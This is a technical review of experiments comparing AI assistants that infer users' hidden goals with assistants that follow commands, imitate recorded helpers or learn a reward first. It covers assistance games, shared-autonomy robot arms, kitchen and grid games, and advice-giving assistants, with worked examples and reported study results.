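# Experiments comparing AI assistants that infer goals with assistants that follow commands

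## What is being compared

Goal-inferring assistants are AI systems that treat the user's goal as unknown. They estimate what the goal might be, update that estimate using evidence from the user's words and actions, and use it to choose how to help. Since the 2000s, researchers have compared these assistants with systems that don't keep such an estimate and instead carry out commands as given, copy what people did in the past, or maximise a reward function learned beforehand. The tests cover robot arms, kitchen games, house building in Minecraft and, most recently, chat assistants that run on language models. They measure whether inferring the goal gets users more help for less effort than following their instructions literally, and how much damage a wrong inference does.

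*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who lays three plates on a dinner table and then says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't say how many. An assistant that considers only the words has no reason to bring three of each, since two of each would also satisfy the request. An autocomplete system predicts the user's next action from the plates and performs it. It may well fetch cutlery, because cutlery tends to follow plates, but it may also set down a fourth plate if most of the tables in its training data had four. With reward learning, designers first fit a reward function to human feedback and then have the system maximise that function as if it were known for certain. If earlier users gave their best ratings to tables set for four, the system brings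 this user four forks.

A goal-inferring assistant considers which dinners the person might be preparing. Three plates fit a dinner for three much better than one for two or six, so it brings three forks and three knives. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. The listener considers why this person would say these words in this situation, whereas a literal listener takes the words at face value. The distinction is less clear in running systems, because a neural network that has copied enough human helpers might also bring three of each without containing an explicit list of goals.

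### The assistance game

The formal version of the problem is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treated helping as a planning problem in which the user's goal is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and a longer journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), with the same title as the 2007 paper, developed the theory and tested it with people. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled the human as a second player instead of as part of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. They note that a robot would go wrong if it simply adopted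 the inferred function as its own, because it should learn that a person wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the Minecraft house-building study, give a definition that covers both versions. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states S (where the plates, the cutlery and the two players are);
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant, which need not be the same;
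- a set Θ of possible goal parameters, of which one, θ, is the real one (here, the number of diners);
- a rule for how the state changes after both have acted;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, on both actions and on the hidden θ, and which both players receive;
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

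Chance draws the starting state and θ, and only the human sees θ. The human's policy π_H gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal. The assistant's policy π_R cannot depend on θ. It depends instead on the whole history of states and actions, because something the user did ten steps ago may still be evidence about the goal when the present state no longer shows it. A pair of policies earns the joint expected return

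J(π_H, π_R) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T ],

where R_t is the shared reward at step t and the average runs over goals, starting states and the chance in both players' choices. J contains no bonus for guessing the goal correctly. Learning about θ pays only so far as it leads to better help, and the same holds for any trouble the human takes to make the goal clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property of the game: the shared reward alone gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

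*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a much smaller version, repeated over many rounds. In each round, the human has a private preference and acts once. The assistant sees only that action, then responds once. Preferences may differ from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions can't change them.

In all these definitions, the human knows θ fully. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that people are often still learning what they want, and that methods which treat every choice as a noisy expression of a settled preference can then fail. They study a robot that helps someone through a series of gambles while that person is still learning which ones pay.

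### From evidence to a belief

The assistant's belief is a probability for each possible goal, and Bayes' rule updates it. When the user takes action a in state s, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have done a, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

new P(θ) = old P(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ) / Z,

with Z as the rescaling constant. Suppose that only two goals are possible, dinner for three and dinner for four, and that the assistant starts at 0.5 for each. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) After the third plate the user turns to the cutlery. A host of three would do so at this point with probability 0.8, a host of four with probability 0.2, since a host of four would usually fetch another plate first. The products are 0.40 and 0.10, and after rescaling the belief stands at 0.8 for three diners and 0.2 for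 four. The wording of the request adds nothing here: both hosts would say "forks and knives", so it multiplies both goals by the same factor. Next the user puts out three glasses and stops, which a host of three does with probability 0.9 and a host of four with probability 0.3. The products are now 0.72 and 0.06, and the belief in three diners rises to about 0.92.

The assistant must not count its own actions as evidence of the user's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if it does, it may infer from its own inaction so far that the goal requires no help.

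The figures 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, which determine the update, come from a human model, a program that predicts what a person with a given goal would do. A common choice assumes that people are roughly rational. The probability of an action grows with exp(K × Q), where Q is the action's value for the goal and K sets how reliably people pick the best action. At K = 0 the model's users act at random, so their actions carry no information about their goals. At a very high K, a single mistake by a real user can make the true goal seem almost impossible. Fern and colleagues start with a model of this kind and correct it as they observe the particular user. The other common approach is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from recordings to copy what people did.

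The same action can support different conclusions, depending on how the robot models the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office that makes paperclips and staples. The human values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who considers only her own two items makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A human who takes the robot's learning into account does so for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = 0.49, making one of each gives her 0.02 less immediate reward than making two staples. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make 50 of both, worth 50. A robot that sees one of each should therefore infer that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human is short-sighted, but only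 that θ is somewhere in that range if she is far-sighted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats the fact that the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, not just the observed action, as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

### Fixing the human model

Solving the full game means finding the pair of policies with the highest J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the only information such a pair needs from the past is the robot's current belief and the state of the world. They also acknowledge the problem that designers can program the robot but not the person.

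Experimenters usually get round this by choosing one human model and holding it fixed. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant alone faces a planning problem. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the assistant acts step by step while part of the state stays hidden. In an assistance POMDP, the hidden part is θ. Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of worlds that look the same, one for each goal. The assistant is in one of these worlds and has to work out which from what the user does. A policy that earns the highest J in this problem is called a best response to the human model, but it isn't guaranteed to work well with people who behave differently from the model.

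Fern and Tadepalli proved that even this reduced problem is PSPACE-complete, so it has no known fast general algorithm. The proof holds even when the world itself is deterministic. A program can list a dozen goals and update the probability of each, but it can't do this for the more than 10^400 goals in the Minecraft study.

The dinner example also shows what planning adds to a belief. Suppose bringing the wrong number of forks means one extra trip. If the assistant's belief in three diners is 0.8, bringing three sets leads to an expected 0.2 extra trips. A clarifying question would remove that risk, so the value of information is 0.2 trips. If the interruption bothers the user as much as a tenth of a trip would, the assistant should ask. Once the glasses are out, the expected number of extra trips falls to about 0.08, and asking would bother the user more than it would help. Many goal-inferring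 assistants cannot make this calculation. Both Fern and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP, which scores each action as though the assistant will know the goal for certain after the next step. Under that assumption the assistant never has a reason to ask, because it would learn the same thing by waiting one step. An experiment with such an assistant therefore tests only how well it infers goals from behaviour, not how well it uses questions.

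### The baselines

Experimenters have compared goal-inferring assistants with six kinds of alternative. Only two are command-following baselines, which carry out the user's explicit input without modelling the goal behind it.

One baseline is direct execution, in which a robot arm follows the joystick exactly. If an assistant that predicts the target does better, handing over some control was worth it on that task. But the gain may have little to do with understanding the user's goal, because joysticks are clumsy and an arm that always reached for the nearest object might provide much of the same benefit.

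The other baseline is an assistant that follows instructions literally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built two versions for a puzzle with coloured keys and doors. When asked for "the red key" when there are several, one version picks a red key at random and the other fulfils the request in the most efficient way. If a goal-inferring assistant beats these versions, that shows that context supplies something the words lack. The size of its advantage depends on how many ambiguous requests the experimenters wrote, because both kinds of assistant would mostly do the same thing on a fully explicit request. The literal versions also never see the user's actions, so a full goal-inferring assistant has more evidence as well as a different way of reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address this by adding a version that infers goals from words alone and another that infers them from actions alone.

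Imitation trains a system to copy recorded helpers. For language models this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a pretrained model on examples of good assistance. An imitator may have learned to infer goals implicitly, since the helpers it copies were responding to what their partners seemed to want. If a goal-inferring assistant beats an imitator, the result shows that its training method made better use of the available data. An imitator trained on only a few recorded sessions can lose for lack of examples, and more recordings might change the result.

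An autocomplete assistant receives no commands. Laidlaw and colleagues model theirs on the programming tool GitHub Copilot: it predicts the user's next actions without knowing the goal and performs them when it is confident. If a goal-inferring assistant outperforms it, the result shows that complementing the user works better than anticipating their actions, but not that it works better than following commands. The result also depends on how confident the autocomplete assistant must be before it acts, because a high threshold limits how often it can help.

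A separately learned reward is the baseline closest to how companies have trained chat assistants, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A fair test gives both assistants the same amount of feedback, so the remaining difference is that the baseline stops learning before it starts to help, while the goal-inferring assistant keeps learning as it helps. If the reward learned in advance is already nearly right, further learning can improve the help only a little. The Minecraft study doesn't include this baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF relies on people comparing single responses, but more than half of a building assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They compare against SFT instead, so their study doesn't show how their assistant would perform against one trained with RLHF.

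In the last alternative, the user works alone. This comparison is the easiest to interpret and the easiest for the assistant to win, whether experimenters count actions, minutes or ratings. A win shows that the assistant was better than nothing, but some help requires hardly any knowledge of the goal. For example, digging out a foundation is useful for almost any house. In one of Fern and colleagues' test games, the user walks through a grid of rooms while the assistant opens doors. They estimate that an assistant opening doors at random would still save the user a quarter of the actions. To attribute a saving to goal inference, an experiment needs to compare the assistant with one that acts just as readily but has no information about the user's goal.

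## Robot arms: executing the joystick command or predicting the target

The simplest command-following baseline is direct teleoperation, in which the robot arm executes the user's joystick commands without assistance. Joysticks are noisy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, so the user can't control every direction of movement at once. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) describe direct teleoperation as tedious and note that it makes many goals impossible to reach.

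Shared autonomy combines the user's steering with movements that the robot chooses. In the experiments below, the robot usually has a list of objects that the user might want to grasp. It estimates from the steering which one the user wants and helps move the hand to it. This is an assistance POMDP in which the hidden θ is the target object. The user gives no verbal instruction, so the steering is both the command and the evidence about the goal.

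### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed a formula that covers many older kinds of assistance, and they developed it further in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

robot's next position = (1 − α)U + αP.

U is the position the user commands, P is the position the robot predicts it should take next, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula gives direct teleoperation, and at α = 1 the robot ignores the user.

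The robot first predicts the target. The simplest predictor picks the object closest to where the user is steering. A better one also considers where the user started. It compares the user's route so far, plus the best remaining route to an object, with the best route to that object from the start. If an object would make the user's route a long detour, it probably isn't the target. With S for the starting point, C for the cost of a route and C* for the cost of the best route, the probability of object G is proportional to

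P(G) × exp(−C(S→U) − C*(U→G)) / exp(−C*(S→G)).

The robot then plans a movement towards the most probable object and sets α according to its confidence. In their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cups stand 24 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 18 cm to the left and the other 18 cm to the right. Both are about 30 cm away, but the left one is slightly closer, so the simplest predictor picks it. The user pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second. With D at 50 cm, confidence is 0.4, and we can set α to the same value. On its own, the robot would move towards the left cup at 8 cm forward and 6 cm left per second. The blend moves the hand 9.2 cm forward and 2.4 cm left per second. A user who wants the right cup now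 has to push right at 4 cm per second to keep the hand going straight. This measure of confidence also rises as the hand approaches the left cup, even if the hand is going there only because the robot is pulling it.

### Hindsight optimisation

Blending gives little help until one object stands out, and on a crowded table that may happen late or never. Javdani and colleagues instead have the robot help with all the possible targets at once, in proportion to their probabilities. For each action a that the robot could take, it computes

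Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u),

and it chooses the action with the lowest result. Here x is the robot's position, u is the user's input, b(g) is the probability that the user wants object g, and Q_g is the expected cost of getting to g if the robot starts with action a. (Q is a cost here, so lower is better.) The cost includes the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command, which discourages the robot from departing far from what the user asked for.

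Hindsight optimisation is another name for the QMDP shortcut, so the robot never has a reason to ask which object the user wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits teleoperation, because the user constantly supplies new evidence and would probably find questions frustrating. They update the goal probabilities from the user's inputs alone, so that the robot's own movements don't reinforce whichever goal it already rates most likely.

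In the two-cup example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cup. If the cost of reaching a cup is proportional to the remaining distance, the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost by adding a probability-weighted average of two velocities to the user's command. One velocity is 8 cm forward and 6 cm left per second, and the other is 8 cm forward and 6 cm right. The sideways parts cancel, so the robot immediately pushes the hand forward, even though it doesn't yet know which cup the user wants. If the user then nudges the joystick to the right and the probability of the right cup rises to 0.8, the average becomes 8 cm forward and 3.6 cm right per second. Once the hand is directly between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both. From there, the robot helps more only as one cup becomes more probable than the other, much as it does in blending.

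### Less effort, but not always a better rating

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of 10 people with robotics experience. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and each participant used two joysticks to pick up each object once with each method. Both methods used the same goal predictor, so the study tested how a robot should act on its belief about the user's goal. The study didn't test whether inferring the goal works better than following commands, because participants used direct teleoperation only for practice.

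Participants finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021). They noticed that they were faster, but still leaned towards blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), their average answer was 2.9. When they rated how much they would like to use each system, blending got 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study gives no firm evidence of a preference for blending, but it also doesn't show the preference for hindsight optimisation that Javdani and colleagues had expected.

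Participants' comments were mostly about control. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the arm was acting on its own. Another disliked hindsight optimisation at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, so some of the resistance may have come from unfamiliarity.

In the recorded movements, some participants who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only corrected its course. One of them never steered in the direction in which the assistance always led towards every object. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the arm when it used hindsight optimisation. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved had it known the target for certain, and the participant's inputs sometimes opposed that movement too. Better goal inference would not have fixed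 this, because the robot was heading for the right object by a route the participant didn't want. The participant was still faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending.

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 study found a closer link between speed and preference. Across its tasks, users generally preferred the help that saved them more time (a correlation of 0.66). The exceptions were mostly on easy tasks with correct predictions, where some people preferred weaker, slightly slower help because they felt more in control. Others didn't realise the robot had taken over, since it was moving as they intended.

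Two earlier studies disagreed about whether users prefer autonomy. You and Hauser found that users preferred full autonomy for a complicated movement problem in simulation, whereas Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for tasks such as grasping. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that autonomy was much faster than manual control in the first study and about equally fast in the second, which may explain the disagreement. If so, people will give up control when it saves them enough time, though participants in the 2015 study worked faster with assistance and still did not prefer it.

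### What a wrong prediction costs

The 2012 study is also the one that measured the cost of errors most directly. Eight students controlled a robot arm with their own body movements, which a camera system tracked, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa varied three things:

- whether the object was easy to reach or at the edge of the user's range;
- whether the robot predicted the right object (because they had told it the answer) or at first the wrong one (because it always picked the closest);
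- whether the help was timid, never taking full control, or aggressive, taking over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

Every participant did all eight combinations. Here too, direct teleoperation was only part of the training.

An average trial took about 28 seconds. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and a hard task added 22.9. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help on average, but the robot was wrong half the time by design. On hard tasks with correct predictions, aggressive help was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be more efficient overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That estimate is rough, since it is based on eight participants and two objects, and it would probably differ for another task. The 2013 article concludes that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence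 in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

Users can often recover from a wrong prediction. When the arm set off towards the wrong object, participants quickly steered against it, which lowered the robot's confidence in its prediction and gave them back control. But participants steered less precisely when the robot controlled most of the movement, which made their target harder to predict.

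Dragan and Srinivasa also ran both predictors on the recorded movements. The one that used the starting point identified the right object for much more of each movement than the one that picked the closest object. Its remaining errors came largely from its model of human movement, which assumed that people take short routes, while some participants moved one joint at a time. When two objects lay in a line from the starting point, a small deviation was enough to make it predict the farther one.

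A user may also change their mind. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a study in which people switched between items of stationery partway through a reach, which makes the robot's predictions swing between certain and uncertain. Even a correct prediction can save little effort if the user can't tell what the robot has predicted. In an example from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot has correctly predicted that the user wants a tissue, but the most efficient path also leads towards a cup, so the user keeps steering. The proposed remedy is a path that makes the robot's target obvious.

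### Helping without a fixed list of targets

Blending and hindsight optimisation both need a list of possible targets and a model of how people steer towards them. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used a method that needs neither, and that doesn't need to know in advance how the machine responds to commands. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action from sensor readings and the user's input. The reward combined a known part, such as a penalty for crashing, with feedback from the user, typically a signal of success or failure at the end of a trial. Most of the learning could happen in simulation before a real user was involved.

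When it assists, the system discards every action whose estimated value is too low and takes the remaining action closest to the user's input. A setting controls how much poor steering it tolerates. Reddy and colleagues had it stay close to the user's input, rather than always take the best action, because people steer by watching what their inputs do, and a machine that keeps ignoring those inputs makes their steering worse. The system doesn't explicitly estimate the user's goal. Any inference happens inside its network, so it is a borderline case of a goal-inferring assistant.

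The assistant was tested on flying rather than on a robot arm. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and four flew a real quadrotor in a pilot study. Assisted pilots succeeded substantially more often and crashed less than people flying under direct control, without assistance. Part of this gain probably required no knowledge of the user's goal, because much of flying well is staying in the air, which helps whatever the destination.

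*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a fixed list of goals, by using a language model to propose goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning the plate, from a description of the scene and revise them as the scene changes. The robot raises the probability of a goal when the joystick input points the same way as the movement it would make for that goal. Once a goal's probability passes 0.8, the robot blends in its own movement with a weight (α) of only 0.1, so the user can always override it. If the input points away from every proposed goal, the robot doesn't help.

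Twelve people tried this system on tabletop tasks, along with direct teleoperation and two recent alternatives, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER settles on a single goal and then carries out the whole task by itself. SAPS blends in movements from a large pretrained model, and users told it their goal aloud. The new system was about as fast and as successful as direct teleoperation, but users spent less time working the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred it, and the other preferred direct teleoperation. Users complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses and that SAPS resisted their inputs. Eight people ranked SAPS last, although it had the least uncertainty about the goal.

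On tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, the new system reached a 100% success rate by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But participants repeated these tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

Other recent comparisons with direct teleoperation found gains in accuracy or time. In *SUBTA*, Liu, Baskaran and colleagues (2026) had 12 users do a two-armed assembly task and found that a system that estimates the user's intention improved the positioning of parts and reduced mental demand. The system also steadied the user's movements, which may account for part of the difference. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) covers people who steer a robot at home through electrical signals from their muscles. By the last day, they were faster when they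 had automatic help with lining up the robot and moving between rooms, at a similar workload. The help saved the most time on tasks that took the robot through several rooms. When users could see the object up close, manual control was sometimes just as efficient.

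## Learning a reward first or inferring the goal while helping

Unlike a robot arm under a joystick, an assistant that acts by itself doesn't receive a constant stream of commands, so it needs another way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. In the two-stage method, it learns a reward function first and then optimises it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a look back at the gambling-assistant paper by Chan and colleagues, describes a very ambitious version that people once considered, which was to recover human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise them. In an assistance game, a single policy learns what the user wants while helping them.

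### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested the single-policy approach in two games and on a record of real file use. Like hindsight optimisation, their assistant chooses actions by their expected cost across all possible goals. Calculating those costs exactly is slow, so they also tried an approximation called policy rollout. The program simulates taking one helpful action, after which the user finishes the task alone, and adds up the cost.

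Twelve computer science graduate students played both games. In the first, they crossed a grid of 49 rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door before each move unless the assistant had already opened the right one. The assistant saved 55% of user actions with rollout and 51% with a simpler method that never updated its model of the user. Opening doors at random saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, so inferring the goal closed about half the gap.

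In the second game, players cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients kept behind shelf doors. The assistant saved 64% with rollout and 54% without. The version without rollout tended to wait until one recipe was clearly the most likely, while the version with rollout started helping sooner. Fern and colleagues give no figure for a random helper in the kitchen, so some of the saving may come from steps that many recipes share.

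In both games, Fern and colleagues compared the number of actions each player took with a calculated baseline, the fewest actions a perfect player would need alone. Real people sometimes take detours, so this baseline probably understates how much the assistant helped them. Using it also means that the games include no comparison with a system that learns a reward first.

The file-use test comes closer to one. An existing program, the folder predictor, had learned from past behaviour which folders a user was likely to want. It suggested three and did not revise them if the user ignored them. Fern and colleagues used its predictions as their assistant's starting belief, then let the assistant make new suggestions after each click and consider every folder, including ones the user had never opened. They ran both programs on 810 recorded requests with a simulated user. The folder predictor averaged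 1.37 clicks and the assistant 1.23, compared with 2.6 for the standard Windows dialogue. When both programs could consider all the folders, inferring the goal during the task and revising the suggestions lowered the average from 1.32 to 1.23. Most of the benefit over Windows therefore came from what the folder predictor had learned beforehand.

### Three things a single policy can do

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) makes a general argument against separating learning from acting. It treats the two-stage method as an assistance game with an extra rule that all communication about the reward must finish before the work begins. Removing this rule can't make the best possible policy worse and can make it better. Shah and colleagues use small simulated kitchens to show how.

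In one kitchen, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but every pie needs dough, so the dough is safe to prepare in advance. The single policy makes the dough, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and then finishes the pie. A two-stage robot can't follow this plan, which involves acting, then learning, then acting again. It has to find out which filling she wants before it starts cooking, or else guess.

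In another kitchen, the robot knows the user wants apple pie, but some apples may have worms. It doesn't know whether she would want wormy apples in the compost or the rubbish. The robot with a single policy asks only if it finds worms. The two-stage robot must decide at the start whether to ask about something that may never happen. Suppose one batch in five has worms. A two-stage robot that always asks will interrupt the user five times as often as the single-policy robot, and four in five of the answers will be useless. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, cite this work for the point that an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions depend on it.

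In the third behaviour, the robot learns without asking questions. If the user starts making a dessert herself, the ingredients she picks up are evidence of what she wants, and the robot can watch before committing itself. A two-stage system can also learn from behaviour, but once it starts work, it ignores any further actions by the user that might show its reward is wrong.

These kitchens are demonstrations in tiny worlds with programmed humans. They prove that the behaviours are possible and that the timing rule excludes them. They don't measure how often such situations arise in real kitchens or how much effort a real user would save.

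### Questions that emerged in training

In Shah and colleagues' kitchens, the designers provided an action for asking about the pie. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, gave their assistant no language or list of questions. They trained two neural networks together on a grid containing two kinds of object. One, the principal, stood in for the user and could see which kind to collect, but the assistant couldn't. Each correct object earned both of them a point, each wrong one lost them a point, and the target changed from game to game. Since the assistant received no rewards during a game, it had to infer the target by watching its partner.

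With a full view of the grid, the pair averaged 4.6 points. A principal trained to work alone averaged 4.0, and the pair averaged 4.9 when the assistant could also see the target. When Woodward and colleagues deducted 0.4 points for each move the principal made, the pair still scored 3.6, with the assistant collecting 3.2 of those points, while the lone principal's score fell to 1.2. In some games the principal stayed still, and the assistant had learned to treat that as evidence about the target too.

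Two further experiments hid most of the grid. In one, each network could see only one cell around itself. The assistant walked alongside the principal until the principal made a revealing move, then went off to collect objects by itself. The other experiment used a short L-shaped corridor with a single object. The assistant already knew the target in half the games, and the principal lost points for moving, so volunteering information was wasteful. The networks developed an exchange that works like a question and an answer. An assistant that didn't know the target moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

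For the user study, the networks learned from images of the grid to collect lemons or plums. Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant gain. The study compared the assistant only with people playing alone, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that had learned a reward beforehand would have done better or worse.

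In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. In the remaining games, the average score was 4.7, about as good as with the network it had trained with. These averages imply that a game with the wrong fruit scored only about half a point. By the same rough calculation, people would have done better alone if the assistant had been wrong in more than about a fifth of games. Woodward and colleagues think the assistants had adapted too closely to their training partners. In the experiment with one-cell views, for example, each pair always made the same first move, but the direction varied between pairs, and a person has no way of knowing which one a given assistant expects. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

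### When the model of the user is wrong

*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) studies a related problem, in which the person and the robot both know the task but the person has private preferences about who does what. Someone unloading a dishwasher, for example, may prefer to handle the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot. The reward is the sum of a term for the task, a term for the robot's own constraints and a term for the person's preferences, and only the preference term is hidden from the robot.

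Their method, the Bayesian Learner, keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences. It assumes that people choose their actions expecting the robot to respond in the best possible way. A second version adds a bonus for steering towards situations where the person's next action would be informative. Zhao and colleagues compared both versions with two alternatives. One used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, to learn a single combined reward from the team's behaviour. The other assumed that people deliberately teach the robot through their actions.

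All four robots cleared objects from a shared workspace, including some that took both partners to lift. In simulation, the robot whose model of the human matched its partner generally performed best. The robot that expected a teacher did best with a simulated teacher, and the Bayesian Learner did best with partners who expected an ideal response. To make the test fairer, Zhao and colleagues added a simulated partner that fitted none of the robots' assumptions, and both versions of the Bayesian Learner did well with it. The information bonus did not significantly improve performance overall, and it worsened the first round because the robot sometimes did nothing in order to learn.

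Five people then worked with each robot for three rounds. In the last round, teams earned these shares of the best possible reward:

| Robot | Share of best reward |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Learner with information bonus | 86% |
| Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Single combined reward | 62% |
| Robot that expects a teacher | 48% |

Participants also rated the two Bayesian Learners as smoother to work with. With only five participants and no statistical tests, the pilot can't support firm conclusions, but the low score of the robot that expects a teacher fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that people in this task weren't choosing actions to teach. The combined-reward robot kept learning from round to round, so the pilot compares ways of modelling people more than it compares learning a reward first with inferring the goal while helping.

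Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the person could do more serious harm. In simulations of their gambling task, a robot with the correct model improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner they tested. A robot that assumed the person already knew which gambles were good could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

### Advice against taking over

The most direct measured comparison with the two-stage method comes from De Peuter and Kaski. Their assistant starts without knowing the user's reward or biases, and its main way of helping is to suggest an action, which the user may reject. It has to predict those rejections. In its human model, the user first picks an action a, then considers the suggestion a′ and switches with probability

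P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a′) − Q(a)))),

where Q is how good each action looks to the user and β sets how reliably the user picks the better one. If both look equally good, the user switches half the time. A biased user may see a good suggestion as a bad one, so a rejection can be evidence about either the user's goal or the user's bias. The assistant keeps probabilities for both.

In the first test, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. One two-stage baseline watched the user, inferred a reward and a bias, then planned the trip itself. Another asked the user to compare pairs of trips before taking over. A third baseline, partial automation, acted on its own but handed control back to the user when it was too uncertain, and learned from what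 the user did. De Peuter and Kaski regard it as representative of earlier assistance-game methods.

The advisor produced significantly better trips than all of these once the user had made at least 18 choices or answers. A version that could also change the trip directly needed only 8 choices or answers. The two-stage systems had an advantage at the very beginning, because they could fill in a whole trip while the advisor had to wait for the user to act on each suggestion.

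The second test was a stock-management problem in which the user chose how much of three products to make over 50 steps. Some simulated users overestimated demand and others underestimated it.

| Assistance | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Watch 10 user actions, infer a reward, take over | 165.6 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
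| Automation with the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice earned almost as much as automation with perfect knowledge of the reward, but the user had to act at all 50 steps. The two-stage system earned about 11% less and needed only 10 user actions. For users who wanted to do almost nothing, automating immediately from the assistant's initial assumptions, without first observing the user, worked best.

Partial automation kept learning as it worked but scored no better than the system that stopped learning after 10 steps, so learning throughout the task wasn't enough by itself. De Peuter and Kaski found that the advisor's inferences in the trip-planning test were only slightly more accurate than the baselines', too small a difference to explain its lead. They attribute much of the lead to the user being able to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad direct change goes straight into the plan.

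That protection depends on users recognising bad advice, which these simulated users usually did. They also behaved according to the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong, but they did show that inferring a user's bias works better than assuming one. *More Than Irrational* (2025) extends the idea to cognitive limits such as faulty memory. Its assistant estimates both these limits and the user's current beliefs, and is penalised for each intervention.

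### The case for two stages

The argument that a single policy can never do worse applies to the best possible policy, which designers rarely find. Once a reward is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem with no uncertainty about the goal. A single policy must plan over everything it might learn later, which is why most of these experiments have so few goals or rely on shortcuts. Training can also be fragile. In Woodward and colleagues' experiment with images, 64% of training runs failed even with the more stable of their two methods. Theory has also developed slowly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which claims the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, appeared only in 2026.

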